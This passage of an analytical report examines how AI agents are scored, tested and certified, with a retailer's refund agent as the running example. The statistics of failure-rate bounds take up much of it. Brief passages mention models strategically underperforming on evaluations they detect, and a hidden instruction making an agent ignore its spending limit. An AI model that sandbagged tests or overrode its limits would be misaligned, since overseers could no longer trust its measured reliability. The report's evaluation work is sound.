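| Exposed Giants | 5 or more | below 7 | 40% |
| Tight Operators | below 5 | 7 or more | 33% |
| Humble Providers | below 5 | below 7 | 16% |
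| Fortified Leaders | 5 or more | 7 or more | 11% |

The headline finding is that only 11% of the agents are both capable and well defended. This is less bleak than it sounds, because "capable" here means having an attack surface of at least 5, and 44% of all the agents reach the defence threshold. Several infrastructure tools scored higher overall than most of the agents in the top group, but missed it only because their attack surface was 4.8.

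Coding agents and agents that operate a whole computer had the widest attack surfaces and among the weakest defences. Customer-facing agents like the retailer's can usually do less damage because they cannot run code, but Neelou and colleagues warn that this does not mean they are well protected. These agents may issue refunds, reset accounts and change customer records under shared company credentials, with no check on each action. Neelou and colleagues also find that platforms for building such agents are often well defended, but the agents customers build on them do not inherit those defences.

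According to the same analysis, 98% of the agents have the lethal trifecta. This is a strong reason to examine what an agent can read and where it can send data, but a feature that nearly every agent shares does little to help a buyer choose between them. Neelou and colleagues also describe the exceptions inconsistently. They find only two, neither of them a conversational agent, but elsewhere they attribute some conversational agents' lower risk to a missing part of the trifecta.

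The figures on defences are more useful for choosing a product. Public evidence supports only 17% of the points the agents received for defence. Many of the safeguards behind the other 83% may work, but a buyer has to ask the vendor for proof. Thirty-seven percent of the agents do well on logging and monitoring but poorly on the safeguards that prevent or limit harm. A log of a wrong refund, for example, helps the retailer find out what happened but may not recover the money. Thirty-eight percent of the agents complete irreversible actions before monitoring could plausibly trigger a response.

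Some of the reported relationships follow partly from how Adversa AI built the scores. Neelou and colleagues report that tool execution explains 76% of the variation in blast radius, but a strong relationship is unsurprising because the ability to run code is a component of blast radius. They also report that sandboxing, which confines an agent to a restricted environment, cuts residual risk by a factor of about 2.6, and that isolation in the cloud or a container cuts it by a factor of about six. AIRQ uses public documents and has no record of companies' losses, so these ratios don't show that isolation reduces losses by the same amounts.

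Monitoring aside, they find almost no correlation between a vendor's certifications and its agent's defences, and they conclude that certificates cover the company and not the agent. That is a reasonable warning about SOC 2, but they group SOC 2 with AIUC-1, which includes tests of the agent itself. The pooled result therefore shows little about AIUC-1 alone.

Adversa AI's *Agent Rankings* warns that comparing agents from different classes can be a category error. Its list of ten attack surfaces also differs from the ten factors in the published method. For instance, it has "data stores" in place of memory. A buyer who tries to reproduce a ranking should ask which list Adversa AI used.

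The method may be more valuable than the rankings. It is free to use, and its factors suggest good questions for a vendor, even if the retailer never calculates a score. The retailer could ask who can switch off the approval step, which outside addresses the agent can contact, and what evidence shows that the output filter works.

### RiskRubric's six pillars

RiskRubric, launched in September 2025, originally covered only AI models. *RiskRubric Updates* (Catteddu, 2026) describes a second version that also covers agents and MCP servers, which connect AI systems to tools and data through a common protocol. Each system gets a grade from A to F and a score from 0 to 100 that combines six "pillars". Higher scores indicate greater trustworthiness.

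| Pillar | Weight in version 2 | Original weight |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 20% | 25% |
| Excessive Agency | 16% | none |
| Privacy | 16% | 20% |
| Reliability | 16% | 20% |
| Safety | 16% | 15% |
| Transparency | 16% | 15% |
| Reputation | dropped | 5% |

Excessive Agency covers whether a system stays within its scope and authority. It replaces Reputation, which mixed a vendor's track record with its model's behaviour. If the refund agent paid out more than its limit, that would probably count under Excessive Agency, while misreading the refund policy would be closer to a Reliability problem.

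Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *RiskRubric Scoring Methodology* (2026), testers attack a system, and its score depends on the impact and likelihood of each attack and how often it succeeds. The alliance calls the result residual risk. That score is closer to the usual meaning of the term than an AIRQ score is, because the tests can show whether safeguards stop an attack.

An attack success rate does not give the retailer an expected loss, because the test cannot establish how many customers will try to obtain a false refund. If 5% of attempts succeed, 200 attempts a year lead to 10 losses and 20,000 lead to 1,000. The test also misses refunds that the agent gets wrong with honest customers, unless the testers include ordinary conversations.

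The weighted total can also hide a serious weakness. If the refund agent scores 80 on five pillars but only 30 on Excessive Agency, its total is 0.84 × 80 + 0.16 × 30 = 72, the same as an agent that scores 72 on every pillar. Even a zero on Excessive Agency would leave the refund agent with 67. For an agent that handles money, the retailer should set a minimum for that pillar and reject any agent below it, whatever the total. Catteddu writes that version 2 will also adjust the scoring for each type of system, so the weights for agents may differ from these.

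It is unclear whether buyers can get such a score yet. The Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026) scheduled the launch for the third quarter of 2026. In November, after that quarter had ended, Catteddu's article still described the launch as upcoming, though the alliance may not have updated it. The announcement also lists only MCP servers as new coverage, while Catteddu's article of the same day includes agents. Until a vendor can show a version 2 score for its agent, a buyer should not assume one is available.

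### Counting the testers

The first version of RiskRubric relied on one testing system, which the Cloud Security Alliance calls a scanner. For the second version, the alliance has recruited Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk to run their own scanners under a common method, which its *RiskRubric v2 Concept Paper* (2026) presents as a way to make ratings more transparent and trustworthy. Each score now comes with a confidence index. Catteddu says the index is based on the number of distinct scanners that contributed, but he gives no formula and does not specify how many scanners count as high confidence.

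A second tester helps because it may try attacks that the first one missed and makes it less likely that one faulty test will determine the result. The rules for scanner firms also help. Firms must keep their raw test results for audit, state which version of the method they used, and disclose when they score their own products or those of an affiliate. Repeated tests of the same system must also give reasonably stable scores.

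But the number of scanners does not show whether they agree. Scores of 71, 72 and 73 average 72, and so do scores of 50, 72 and 94. If the index only counts scanners, it is the same in both cases, even though the second set should worry a buyer. The count also does not show how much testing each firm did. One firm that ran 10,000 varied conversations may provide better evidence than three firms that ran 50 each.

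Several scanners can also miss the same failures, just as two refund checks can miss the same cases if both rely on a faulty order record. The scanner firms use common indicators, and some of the firms helped write the method. PointGuard AI helped define the indicators for MCP servers. Tarre (2026) reports in *Tumeryk joins Cloud Security Alliance on AI risk scoring* that Tumeryk's chief executive co-authored the concept paper and helped develop the scoring. Their expertise probably improved the method, but if the common indicators omit a type of failure, such as a refund that follows the agent's instructions but breaks the retailer's policy, all three firms may miss it.

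Coverage may also be uneven, because a firm can qualify with a scanner that handles only one type of system. PointGuard AI, for example, emphasises its work on MCP servers and has been testing more than 20,000 of them. A buyer should check how many scanners tested the agent in question, which may be fewer than the number of firms in the programme.

### Vulnerability scores, ladders and cheating rates

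The AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), from the software security organisation OWASP, scores individual weaknesses rather than a whole agent. Adversa AI describes it as complementary to AIRQ, which scores the agent's overall protection. OWASP's list of ten core risks for agents includes misuse of tools, manipulation of memory and actions that nobody can trace afterwards. If a tester found that a hidden instruction could make the refund agent ignore its spending limit, a severity score would help the vendor decide how urgently to fix it, but would not show how many similar weaknesses remain undiscovered.

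MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, uses a scale of levels from R0 to R5. These levels are easy to compare, but a buyer can infer a failure rate from them only if each level corresponds to a measured range of rates. Otherwise, moving up one level could mean a large or small reduction in harm.

A tester can also report a rate directly. Suppose a tester runs two models through 25 scenarios, and one cheats in 1% of runs and the other in 50%. These rates would be easier to interpret than a composite score because each is simply the share of runs in which the model cheated. A gap that large should also matter to a buyer choosing between them.

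The retailer still could not apply the 1% rate to its million conversations and expect 10,000 cases of cheating, because its customers' requests would differ from the test scenarios and its tools and safeguards might change what the model does. The average also doesn't show where the cheating occurs. With 25 scenarios and the same number of runs in each, a model that cheated in 25% of runs in one scenario and never in the others would also have a rate of 1%. If that scenario involved payments, the average would greatly understate the risk of using the model as a refund agent.

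### Three meanings of confidence

A seller who reports "high confidence" in an agent's score could mean that the evidence is good, that several assessors contributed, or that the statistical uncertainty is small. A score can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

AIRQ limits defence scores according to the quality of the evidence. For example, open code that outsiders have tested is better evidence for a refund limit than a sentence in a brochure. But good evidence doesn't mean that a defence works, since careful public tests might prove that the refund limit fails.

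RiskRubric's index concerns the number of assessors, but three firms might examine the refund agent and still run too few conversations to detect a mistake that occurs once in 1,000.

A statistical interval gives the range of failure rates that fits the test results at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose a tester runs 10,000 independent conversations and the refund agent attempts a wrong refund in 50 of them. The observed rate is 0.5%, and a 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 0.7%. More conversations would narrow this range, even if one firm ran all of them and published nothing else. But the interval applies only to the kind of conversations the tester sampled. If all 10,000 came from customers with simple, honest requests, even a narrow interval would be almost no evidence of how the agent handles someone trying to cheat it.

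## What a test run can prove about the failure rate

A tester who finds 50 failures in 10,000 conversations can estimate the agent's failure rate at 0.5%. A run with no failures is harder to interpret. It limits how high the failure rate could plausibly be, but it cannot establish that the rate is zero.

### A run without failures

Suppose the refund agent has the same chance p of paying a wrong refund in every test conversation, and that no result affects another. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, so n conversations in a row go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper confidence bound at 95% is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

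(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 5,000 tests with no failures, the bound is 0.06%. A failure rate at that bound would mean about 600 wrong refunds in the retailer's million conversations a year, costing $72,000.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
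| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 1 |

For routine errors, these numbers are manageable. In the earlier example, the agent let through 1,000 wrong refunds a year, a rate of 0.1%. An agent with that failure rate would have a 61% chance of completing 500 tests without a failure, but only a 0.7% chance of completing 5,000.

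No practical number of tests can show that the data leak is rare enough. Three million tests equal three years of the retailer's conversations, and a clean result would still be consistent with one $5 million leak a year. Checking the assumed 2.4% annual chance of a leak would take about 125 million clean tests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares the chance of a clean run for two agents, one of which fails half as often as the other. With 520 tests and failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean run is about 14 times as likely with the better agent. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, it is only 1.3 times as likely. Kaur argues that below some failure rate, evaluators should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks. For the retailer, that could mean proof that the agent can open only one customer's record at a time.

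The 95% means that if testers repeated the whole exercise many times, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of cases. It does not follow that there is a 95% chance that this agent's rate is below 0.06%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which applies the same formula to false alarms by AI-text detectors, adds that the tester must fix the number of tests in advance. Otherwise a vendor can keep testing until the results look good. If an agent's true rate is 0.06%, a vendor that runs ten series of 5,000 tests has a 40% chance of getting at least one series with no failures, which it could then advertise.

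### When some tests fail

Suppose the refund agent fails in 5 of 5,000 tests. The best estimate of its failure rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong refunds a year. The upper bound is the rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing 5 or fewer failures in 5,000 tests. That rate is about 0.21%, or 2,100 wrong refunds a year, costing $252,000.

This is the Clopper-Pearson bound. *CORE-RL* (2026), which presents a method for testing automated control policies, gives it as a quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k, where k is the number of failures. When k = 0, it reduces to the formula for a clean run. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same family of intervals for repeated pass/fail tests of AI agents.

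*CORE-RL* also separates two percentages that are easy to mix up. The confidence level describes the uncertainty of the test, while the reliability threshold sets the failure rate the buyer will accept. A vendor needs only 59 tests without a failure to claim 95% confidence that an agent is 95% reliable. For the retailer, 95% reliability would allow 50,000 failures a year.

A strict threshold can also reject good agents. Suppose the retailer accepts an agent only if the upper bound on its failure rate is at most 0.1%. In 5,000 tests, the agent could fail at most once. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would be rejected 71% of the time. With 20,000 tests, the retailer could allow 12 failures, and the same agent would pass about 79% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore has testers limit the risks of accepting a bad system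 and rejecting a good one before they choose the number of tests.

Clopper-Pearson works only for counts of failures, and it ignores how much each one costs. Two other bounds apply to the average of any quantity with a fixed minimum and maximum, such as the loss per conversation when no refund can exceed $200. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, set them out for AI agents:

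Hoeffding: average + √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

Empirical Bernstein: average + √(2 × variance × ln(3/δ) / n) + 3 × ln(3/δ) / n

Here δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence, and the tester rescales the quantity to lie between 0 and 1. For simple failure counts, both bounds are much looser than Clopper-Pearson:

| Bound after 5,000 tests | No failures | 5 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.06% | 0.21% |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.25% | 0.47% |
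| Hoeffding | 1.9% | 2.0% |

The order changes when losses are frequent and small. Suppose the agent refunds $1 too much in 30% of conversations, an average loss of 30 cents. A tester who counted failures and assumed each could cost $200 would get a bound of about $62 per conversation. Hoeffding gives $4.14. Empirical Bernstein gives 81 cents, because its margin shrinks when the losses vary little. But Hoeffding's margin depends only on the number of tests, so a tester can calculate it before running any.

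Published bounds are worth recalculating. Zhang and Kang report that a coding agent behaved unsafely in 14.2% of tests, with a Hoeffding bound of 17.1% and an empirical Bernstein bound of 15.7%. If they ran each of their 1,200 problems once, both formulas give about 18.1%. They also recommend a "conformal" bound, which they find tighter still, but it limits the loss in the next conversation, with 95% probability, rather than the failure rate. For an agent that fails once in 1,000 conversations, that limit is zero, because well over 95% of its conversations have no failures.

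### Variants of the same scenario

All these calculations assume independent tests. In practice, a tester might write 100 scenarios and have a model produce 50 variants of each, changing the customer's name, the product or the wording. If the agent misreads the refund policy in one variant, it will probably misread it in other variants of the same scenario, so 5,000 such tests provide less information than 5,000 independent ones.

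Survey statisticians have a standard adjustment for this, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + (variants per scenario − 1) × correlation

With 50 variants and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8. Dividing 5,000 by 10.8 gives the equivalent of about 463 independent tests, so the bound after a clean run rises from 0.06% to about 0.65%, or 6,500 wrong refunds a year. Adding more variants would barely help. At this correlation, each scenario counts as at most five independent tests however many variants it has, so the 100 scenarios count as at most 500.

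The adjustment is rough. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) describes an effective sample size as an approximate match in variance, not an exact replacement for the real sample size in a guarantee. The effective sample size also depends on what is being estimated. In one of the paper's experiments, the same 1,000 rows were worth 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A correlation measured for wrong refunds may therefore be wrong for data leaks. If every test passes, the tester has no failures to compare and must take the correlation from another source.

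One possible source is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 136 families of four closely related simple questions, such as counting the mugs in a picture or following an unusual formatting rule. Kelly and colleagues ran 18 models six times on each question. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then calculated how often a model would get a whole family right, with four tries at each question. The average for the same five models was 86%.

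Small differences between models on a single try became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on a single try and by 29.4 points under this stricter rule.

The results also show that failures cluster on particular questions. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right 61% of the time, but the observed rate was 86%. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and 97.5% correctly on all four tries, so asking it the same question again added almost no information. Variants were more useful because, among the 12 best models, the correlation within a family of variants was only 0.09 to 0.20. At 0.09, the retailer's 5,000 tests would be equivalent to about 924 independent ones, and the bound would be 0.32%.

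These figures are only a loose guide to the refund agent, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already got wrong, most of the errors involved images, and the models had no tools. But the distinction between consistent and intermittent errors matters for refunds too. A failure rate of 0.1% could mean that any conversation occasionally goes wrong, or that one type of order always does. A customer who discovers that type of order can exploit it repeatedly.

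### Failures the grader misses

When a test run has thousands of conversations, another AI model usually judges whether each one failed. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that researchers routinely report the scores such a model gives without correcting for its mistakes or giving a confidence interval.

Automated checks can miss many defects. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand. The agent's automated quality gate passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers confirmed 23 separate defects in them. In another batch, the gate caught two of the nine recurring problems that people found.

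The grading model noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the step where the customer confirms the order, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because its scoring form had no suitable category. The gate ignored the scores and failed a conversation only if the agent stopped responding or broke a hard-coded rule. A buyer who sees "0 failures" should therefore ask what the test counts as a failure.

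If the tester knows how often the grader errs, a standard formula corrects the result. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a version equivalent to this:

true failure rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

After a clean run, the tester has to correct the upper bound, because correcting an estimate of zero gives zero again. Suppose the grader never raises a false alarm but catches only one wrong refund in five. The upper bound from the 5,000 clean tests then rises from 0.06% to 0.06% / 0.2 = 0.3%, or 3,000 wrong refunds a year. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same reasoning to adjust the pass mark instead. To establish a true rate below 0.1% with this grader, the tester must show that the flagged rate is below 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 clean tests instead of the 3,000 needed with a perfect grader.

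False alarms can distort the estimated failure rate when failures are rare. Suppose another grader catches 80% of wrong refunds and wrongly flags 0.5% of good conversations. With a true failure rate of 0.1%, it will flag about 29 of 5,000 conversations, and only four of those will be real failures. The formula recovers the right answer if the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly. But if the tester puts the false alarm rate at 0.55% instead of 0.5%, the estimate drops from 0.1% to 0.04%. Having a person read the 29 flagged conversations is easier in this case.

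Finding the failures the grader missed takes more work, because they are somewhere among the thousands of conversations it passed. A tester can plant known wrong refunds and count how many the grader catches. Asking the same grader repeatedly adds much less information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that on one benchmark, ten ratings from the same model gave as much information as between one and two independent ratings. If the order records are right, comparing the payments with them should catch refund failures that a model reading the transcript would miss.

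### Test conversations and real customers

The mix of conversations in a test can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose the refund agent fails in 0.01% of ordinary conversations and in 2% of disputes about missing parcels, and that disputes make up 5% of the retailer's traffic. Its real failure rate is about 0.11%. A test set with 1% disputes would give a rate of about 0.03%, and one with 50% disputes would give about 1%. A larger sample would not correct either estimate, because each is accurate for its own mix of conversations.

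*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* makes the same point about existing test cases, which often do not follow the distribution expected in use. The retailer can solve part of the problem by testing ordinary conversations and disputes separately and weighting the results by each type's share of real traffic. But it needs to know those shares, and they may change once customers realise they are dealing with an AI agent.

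Even a correct interval may describe only the test set. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its 2026 guidance on evaluation statistics, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the broader population of similar questions. The interval for the population is wider because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the population. A buyer needs at least the population interval, but even that covers only questions similar to the benchmark's, not necessarily those the retailer's customers will ask.

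### Attackers and models that detect tests

Unlike ordinary customers, attackers search for the agent's weaknesses and repeat whatever works. After 5,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.06%. If an attack succeeds at that rate, someone who tries it 1,000 times has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once.

The risk from an attack with several steps depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which a tester has tried each step ten times without success. It calculates how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The test supports a limit of at least 169 attempts if every failure sends the attacker back to the start, but a limit of only 10 if the attacker keeps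 all progress. The retailer can influence which case applies, for example by closing a suspicious conversation and clearing what the agent remembers of it.

Both figures rest on an assumption that the test cannot check. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that no step is easier in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. An attacker who learns from each failure can make that assumption false.

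Testers can also gather much stronger evidence by adapting their attacks. Kaur describes an attack campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe agent and 10% of the time against a safe one. One failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 fixed prompts aimed at a rare harm. But if the campaign succeeded 90% of the time against both, testers would learn nothing from its failure. A high attack success rate doesn't prove that a testing method distinguishes safe agents from unsafe ones.

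A model that recognises tests is a harder problem. Kaur notes that models can strategically underperform on evaluations they detect. If the refund agent's model is unusually careful whenever a conversation looks artificial, all 5,000 results reflect that extra care, and another 5,000 would add little evidence about its failure rate in real use.

The best way to measure routine errors is probably to check real conversations. During a limited launch, the retailer could draw 5,000 at random and have people compare each refund with the order. The same formulas apply, the sample reflects the actual mix of customers during that period, and there is no test for the model to detect. The drawback is that any wrong refunds in the sample are real. The method also can't rule out a leak that happens once in many millions of conversations, or an attacker who hasn't appeared yet.

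### A certificate with a failure rate

AIUC-1 has no published pass mark, so a certificate against it does not commit anyone to a failure rate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose one that would. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. A tester then calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system passes only if the bound is within the limit.

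The second stage uses two existing tools for neural networks that classify inputs. The first, RoMA, takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA uses that distribution to calculate how often an alteration would cause an error. The second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many inputs and adds a Hoeffding margin.

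Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with an automatic emergency brake. They take a limit from aviation, one failure per billion hours of operation, and divide it among three sources of error: glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise. They weight each source by how often the car will encounter it. They describe the case as a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate or sample size.

The missing sample size is a serious gap because, with Hoeffding's formula, a tester would need more than 2 × 10^18 images to shrink the margin to one in a billion at 99% confidence. At a million images a second, that would take over 70,000 years. Even with the exact formula for a run with no failures, the tester would need about 4.6 billion independent tests. The tester would also have to convert between the limit, which is per hour, and the probability the tools calculate, which is per image. The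 example explains what such a certificate would contain, but it is not evidence that anyone could earn one.

Much of the second stage doesn't apply to agents. RoMA needs a network's confidence in each possible answer, but a refund agent produces a series of messages and payments. Levy and Perl acknowledge that language models' scores often fail the test for a normal distribution when the alterations are typing errors, which removes the formal guarantee. In one comparison the estimate was still close, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but the error of 0.17 percentage points is larger than the refund agent's entire failure rate of 0.1%. The method also excludes deliberate attacks and any input outside the agreed range.

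The first stage carries over well to agents. Before it sees any results, the retailer can decide that it will accept at most 0.1% wrong refunds in a stated mix of conversations. The vendor then cannot choose a threshold that its agent happens to meet. The retailer could also divide the limit among sources of error, with separate allowances for, say, ordinary requests and disputes.

### Intervals for compliance scores

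Some assessors combine several measurements into one score and compare it with a threshold. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) adds an interval to one such score, which covers accuracy, robustness and explainability. All three measurements come from the same test cases, so an unusually easy set can raise them together. The paper accounts for this by drawing a new sample from the test cases 2,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating all three measurements on each sample.

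One example from Sokolov and colleagues is a simulated agent with two safeguards. The first decides whether the agent may take an action, and the second checks afterwards whether the action matched the permission. They trained simple statistical models on 700 simulated episodes to stand in for the safeguards, then evaluated the models on another 300. The combined score was 0.808, with a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. Treating the two safeguards' scores as independent gave an interval from 0.773 to 0.843, which is 11% narrower.

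Under the paper's rule, the system passes if the whole interval is above the threshold, fails if the whole interval is below it, and is otherwise undecided. The simulated agent passes with a threshold of 0.75 and is undecided at 0.80. At 0.77, it passes with the narrower interval but not with the correct one. The result also expires, 90 days after issue in the paper's example.

An "undecided" verdict helps a buyer distinguish an agent that needs more testing from one that has failed. The score is much less useful for estimating losses. A score of 0.808 does not mean that 80.8% of the agent's actions were right, and no formula converts it into a number of wrong refunds.

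The interval also leaves out a large source of uncertainty, which is the assessor's choice of how to disturb the inputs when measuring robustness. When Sokolov and colleagues switched from one type of disturbance to another in a related version of the score, every result rose by between 1.1 and 3.4 times the width of its interval. A vendor free to choose the disturbance could therefore raise its score by more than the interval's full width.

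## What is gained and lost by reporting only pass or fail

In a pass-or-fail test, the tester counts failures or calculates a score, compares the result with a threshold and reports only whether the agent passed. This makes the result easy to use but discards part of what the tester learned.

### Two failures allowed in 500 tests

Suppose 30% of the refund agents on the market are unreliable and fail in 1% of conversations, while the other 70% are reliable and fail in 0.05%. Over the retailer's million conversations a year, an unreliable agent would cost $1.2 million in wrong refunds and a reliable one $60,000. A certifier runs 500 independent tests on each agent and passes any agent that fails at most two.

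For rare, independent failures, the Poisson approximation gives the chance of exactly k failures:

P(k failures) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Here m is the average number of failures in 500 tests, which is 5 for an unreliable agent and 0.25 for a reliable one. Adding the chances of zero, one and two failures gives a pass rate of 12.5% for unreliable agents and 99.8% for reliable ones. Of 1,000 agents, about 37 unreliable and 698 reliable would pass, so a pass lowers the chance that an agent is unreliable from 30% to about 5%.

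| Failures in 500 tests | Share of passing agents | Chance the agent is unreliable | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74% | 0.4% | $64,000 |
| 1 | 20% | 7% | $139,000 |
| 2 | 6% | 60% | $741,000 |
| Any pass | 100% | 5% | $118,000 |

All these agents get the same badge. A retailer that saw the failure counts would consider an agent with none but probably refuse one with two, which is more likely than not to be unreliable.

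A stricter cut-off only partly solves the problem. If the certifier allowed no failures, 0.4% of certified agents would be unreliable, but 22% of reliable agents would be denied a certificate by chance.

### The case for a cut-off

The counts can also mislead because they depend partly on luck. In this example, two equally reliable agents would get different counts about 35% of the time, and a ranking would then put one above the other by chance. Under the pass/fail rule, both would pass more than 99% of the time.

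A clear minimum is also easy to write into a contract. The retailer can require its vendor to hold a valid certificate for as long as the agent is in use, and both sides can check whether it has lapsed. A contract based on a score has to specify what happens if the score slips from 82 to 79, or if the assessor changes the scale.

Many buyers won't study detailed results. American refrigerators carry a mandatory label with estimated running costs, and efficient models can also carry the voluntary Energy Star badge. In *How Consumers Respond to Environmental Certification and the Value of Energy Information*, Houde (2014) found that some buyers responded to electricity costs but not to the badge, some valued the badge at far more than the energy it would save them, and others responded to neither. He estimated that this imperfect information cost $12 to $17 per refrigerator sold. A company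 choosing an agent that pays out money has much more reason to read the details than someone buying a refrigerator.

### What grades reward

A cut-off gives vendors little reason to improve an agent that already passes safely. Reducing an agent's failure rate from 0.05% to 0.01% would save the retailer $48,000 a year but raise the agent's chance of passing only from 99.8% to almost 100%. Publishing a grade or failure rate could help the vendor of the better agent win customers.

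Refrigerator makers responded to Energy Star much as this reasoning predicts. Before 2004, a model had to use 10% less electricity than the federal limit to earn the badge. The requirement rose to 15% less in 2004 and 20% less in 2008. In *Bunching with the Stars*, Houde (2022) found that manufacturers clustered their models exactly at the requirement and moved them when it rose, but offered few that went well beyond it. Raising the requirement therefore improved products. Houde suggests that the badge may have crowded out better models, though manufacturers may also have held back to avoid encouraging a stricter standard.

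Grades create other problems, especially when they average several things. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of research on ratings, describes how average scores can encourage health insurers to improve preventive services for many members and neglect cancer care for a few. An average can also hide an agent's dangerous weakness, as the RiskRubric total can.

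Sellers can also raise a score without improving the product. Dranove and Jin cite evidence that hospital report cards encouraged providers to avoid the sickest patients. A vendor could have its refund agent hand every difficult dispute to a person. That might be sensible, but the retailer would have to pay for the staff, and the agent's better score would not show this cost.

### Why a monopoly certifier may reveal very little

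A certifier may also report less detail because doing so is more profitable. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) shows that under certain conditions a monopoly certifier profits most by revealing only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and that it can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Suppose agents are worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to a buyer, with values spread evenly. Each vendor knows what its agent is worth, but buyers don't. The certifier charges just under $50,000 and certifies every agent except the very worst. Buyers then pay $50,000 for a certified agent, the average value, and nothing for an uncertified one, which they assume is the worst. Even the vendor of a $90,000 agent pays the fee, because without a certificate it would earn nothing. The certifier collects almost all the money buyers spend, though they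 learn only that a certified agent isn't the very worst.

If the certifier charged a flat fee and published each agent's exact value, it would earn a quarter as much as it does by reporting only pass or fail. Its most profitable fee would be $25,000, and only the half of vendors with the better agents would pay it.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, work through a similar case and find that the certifier takes the whole surplus without adding to it. The argument needs a certifier with no competitors, vendors that know their agents' quality and can't change it, and buyers that assume the worst about an agent without a certificate. All of these are doubtful for AI agents:

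- **Vendors can improve their agents.** In Albano and Lizzeri (2001), *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, sellers choose their quality. The certifier gives buyers better information and so raises quality, though not to the level that full information would produce.
- **Vendors know their failure rates only roughly.** Celik and Strausz let sellers be partly uncertain. A monopoly certifier then reveals everything sellers already know, by offering certificates at different prices and letting buyers see which one each seller picks. But it holds back on testing that would produce new information. If it gave weaker sellers a more informative test, stronger sellers would want that cheaper option too, since they are more likely to do well on it, and the certifier would have to charge them less to keep them from switching.
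- **A missing certificate may mean little.** While few agents have certificates, buyers have no strong reason to assume the worst about the rest.
- **Other certifiers may enter the market.** Lizzeri found that competition can lead to full disclosure. Dranove and Jin are less optimistic, because sellers can also shop around for the most favourable certificate.

Lizzeri's result is therefore not evidence that any particular agent certificate is uninformative. But it gives buyers a reason to ask how many applicants fail, especially when the certifier publishes no numerical pass mark, as with AIUC-1. A high pass rate would be hard to interpret, though, because AIUC helps companies fix problems before testing.

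### Why coarse grades can inform buyers more

Even a certifier that only wants to inform the public may do better with coarse grades. *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) models voluntary certification that takes every seller the same time and trouble. Sellers know their own quality, which is fixed, and the certifier measures it perfectly. The certifier wants to minimise the average squared error in buyers' estimates of quality.

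Suppose certifying one of the same agents, worth $0 to $100,000, costs its vendor $40,000, and the certifier publishes exact values. A vendor with an $80,000 agent keeps $40,000 after paying for certification. It would get the same without a certificate, because uncertified agents would be worth $40,000 on average. Only vendors with agents worth more than $80,000 therefore apply, and buyers can't tell the other four-fifths of agents apart.

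With a pass mark at $50,000, certified agents are worth $75,000 on average and uncertified ones $25,000. The $50,000 difference covers the cost of certification, so the better half of vendors apply. Buyers learn less about the best agents than they would from exact results, but more about the middle of the market.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen also consider an "honors" scheme, which gives exact grades to the best and a plain pass to the middle group. In this example, it does best:

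| Scheme | Typical error if certification costs $40,000 | Typical error if it costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
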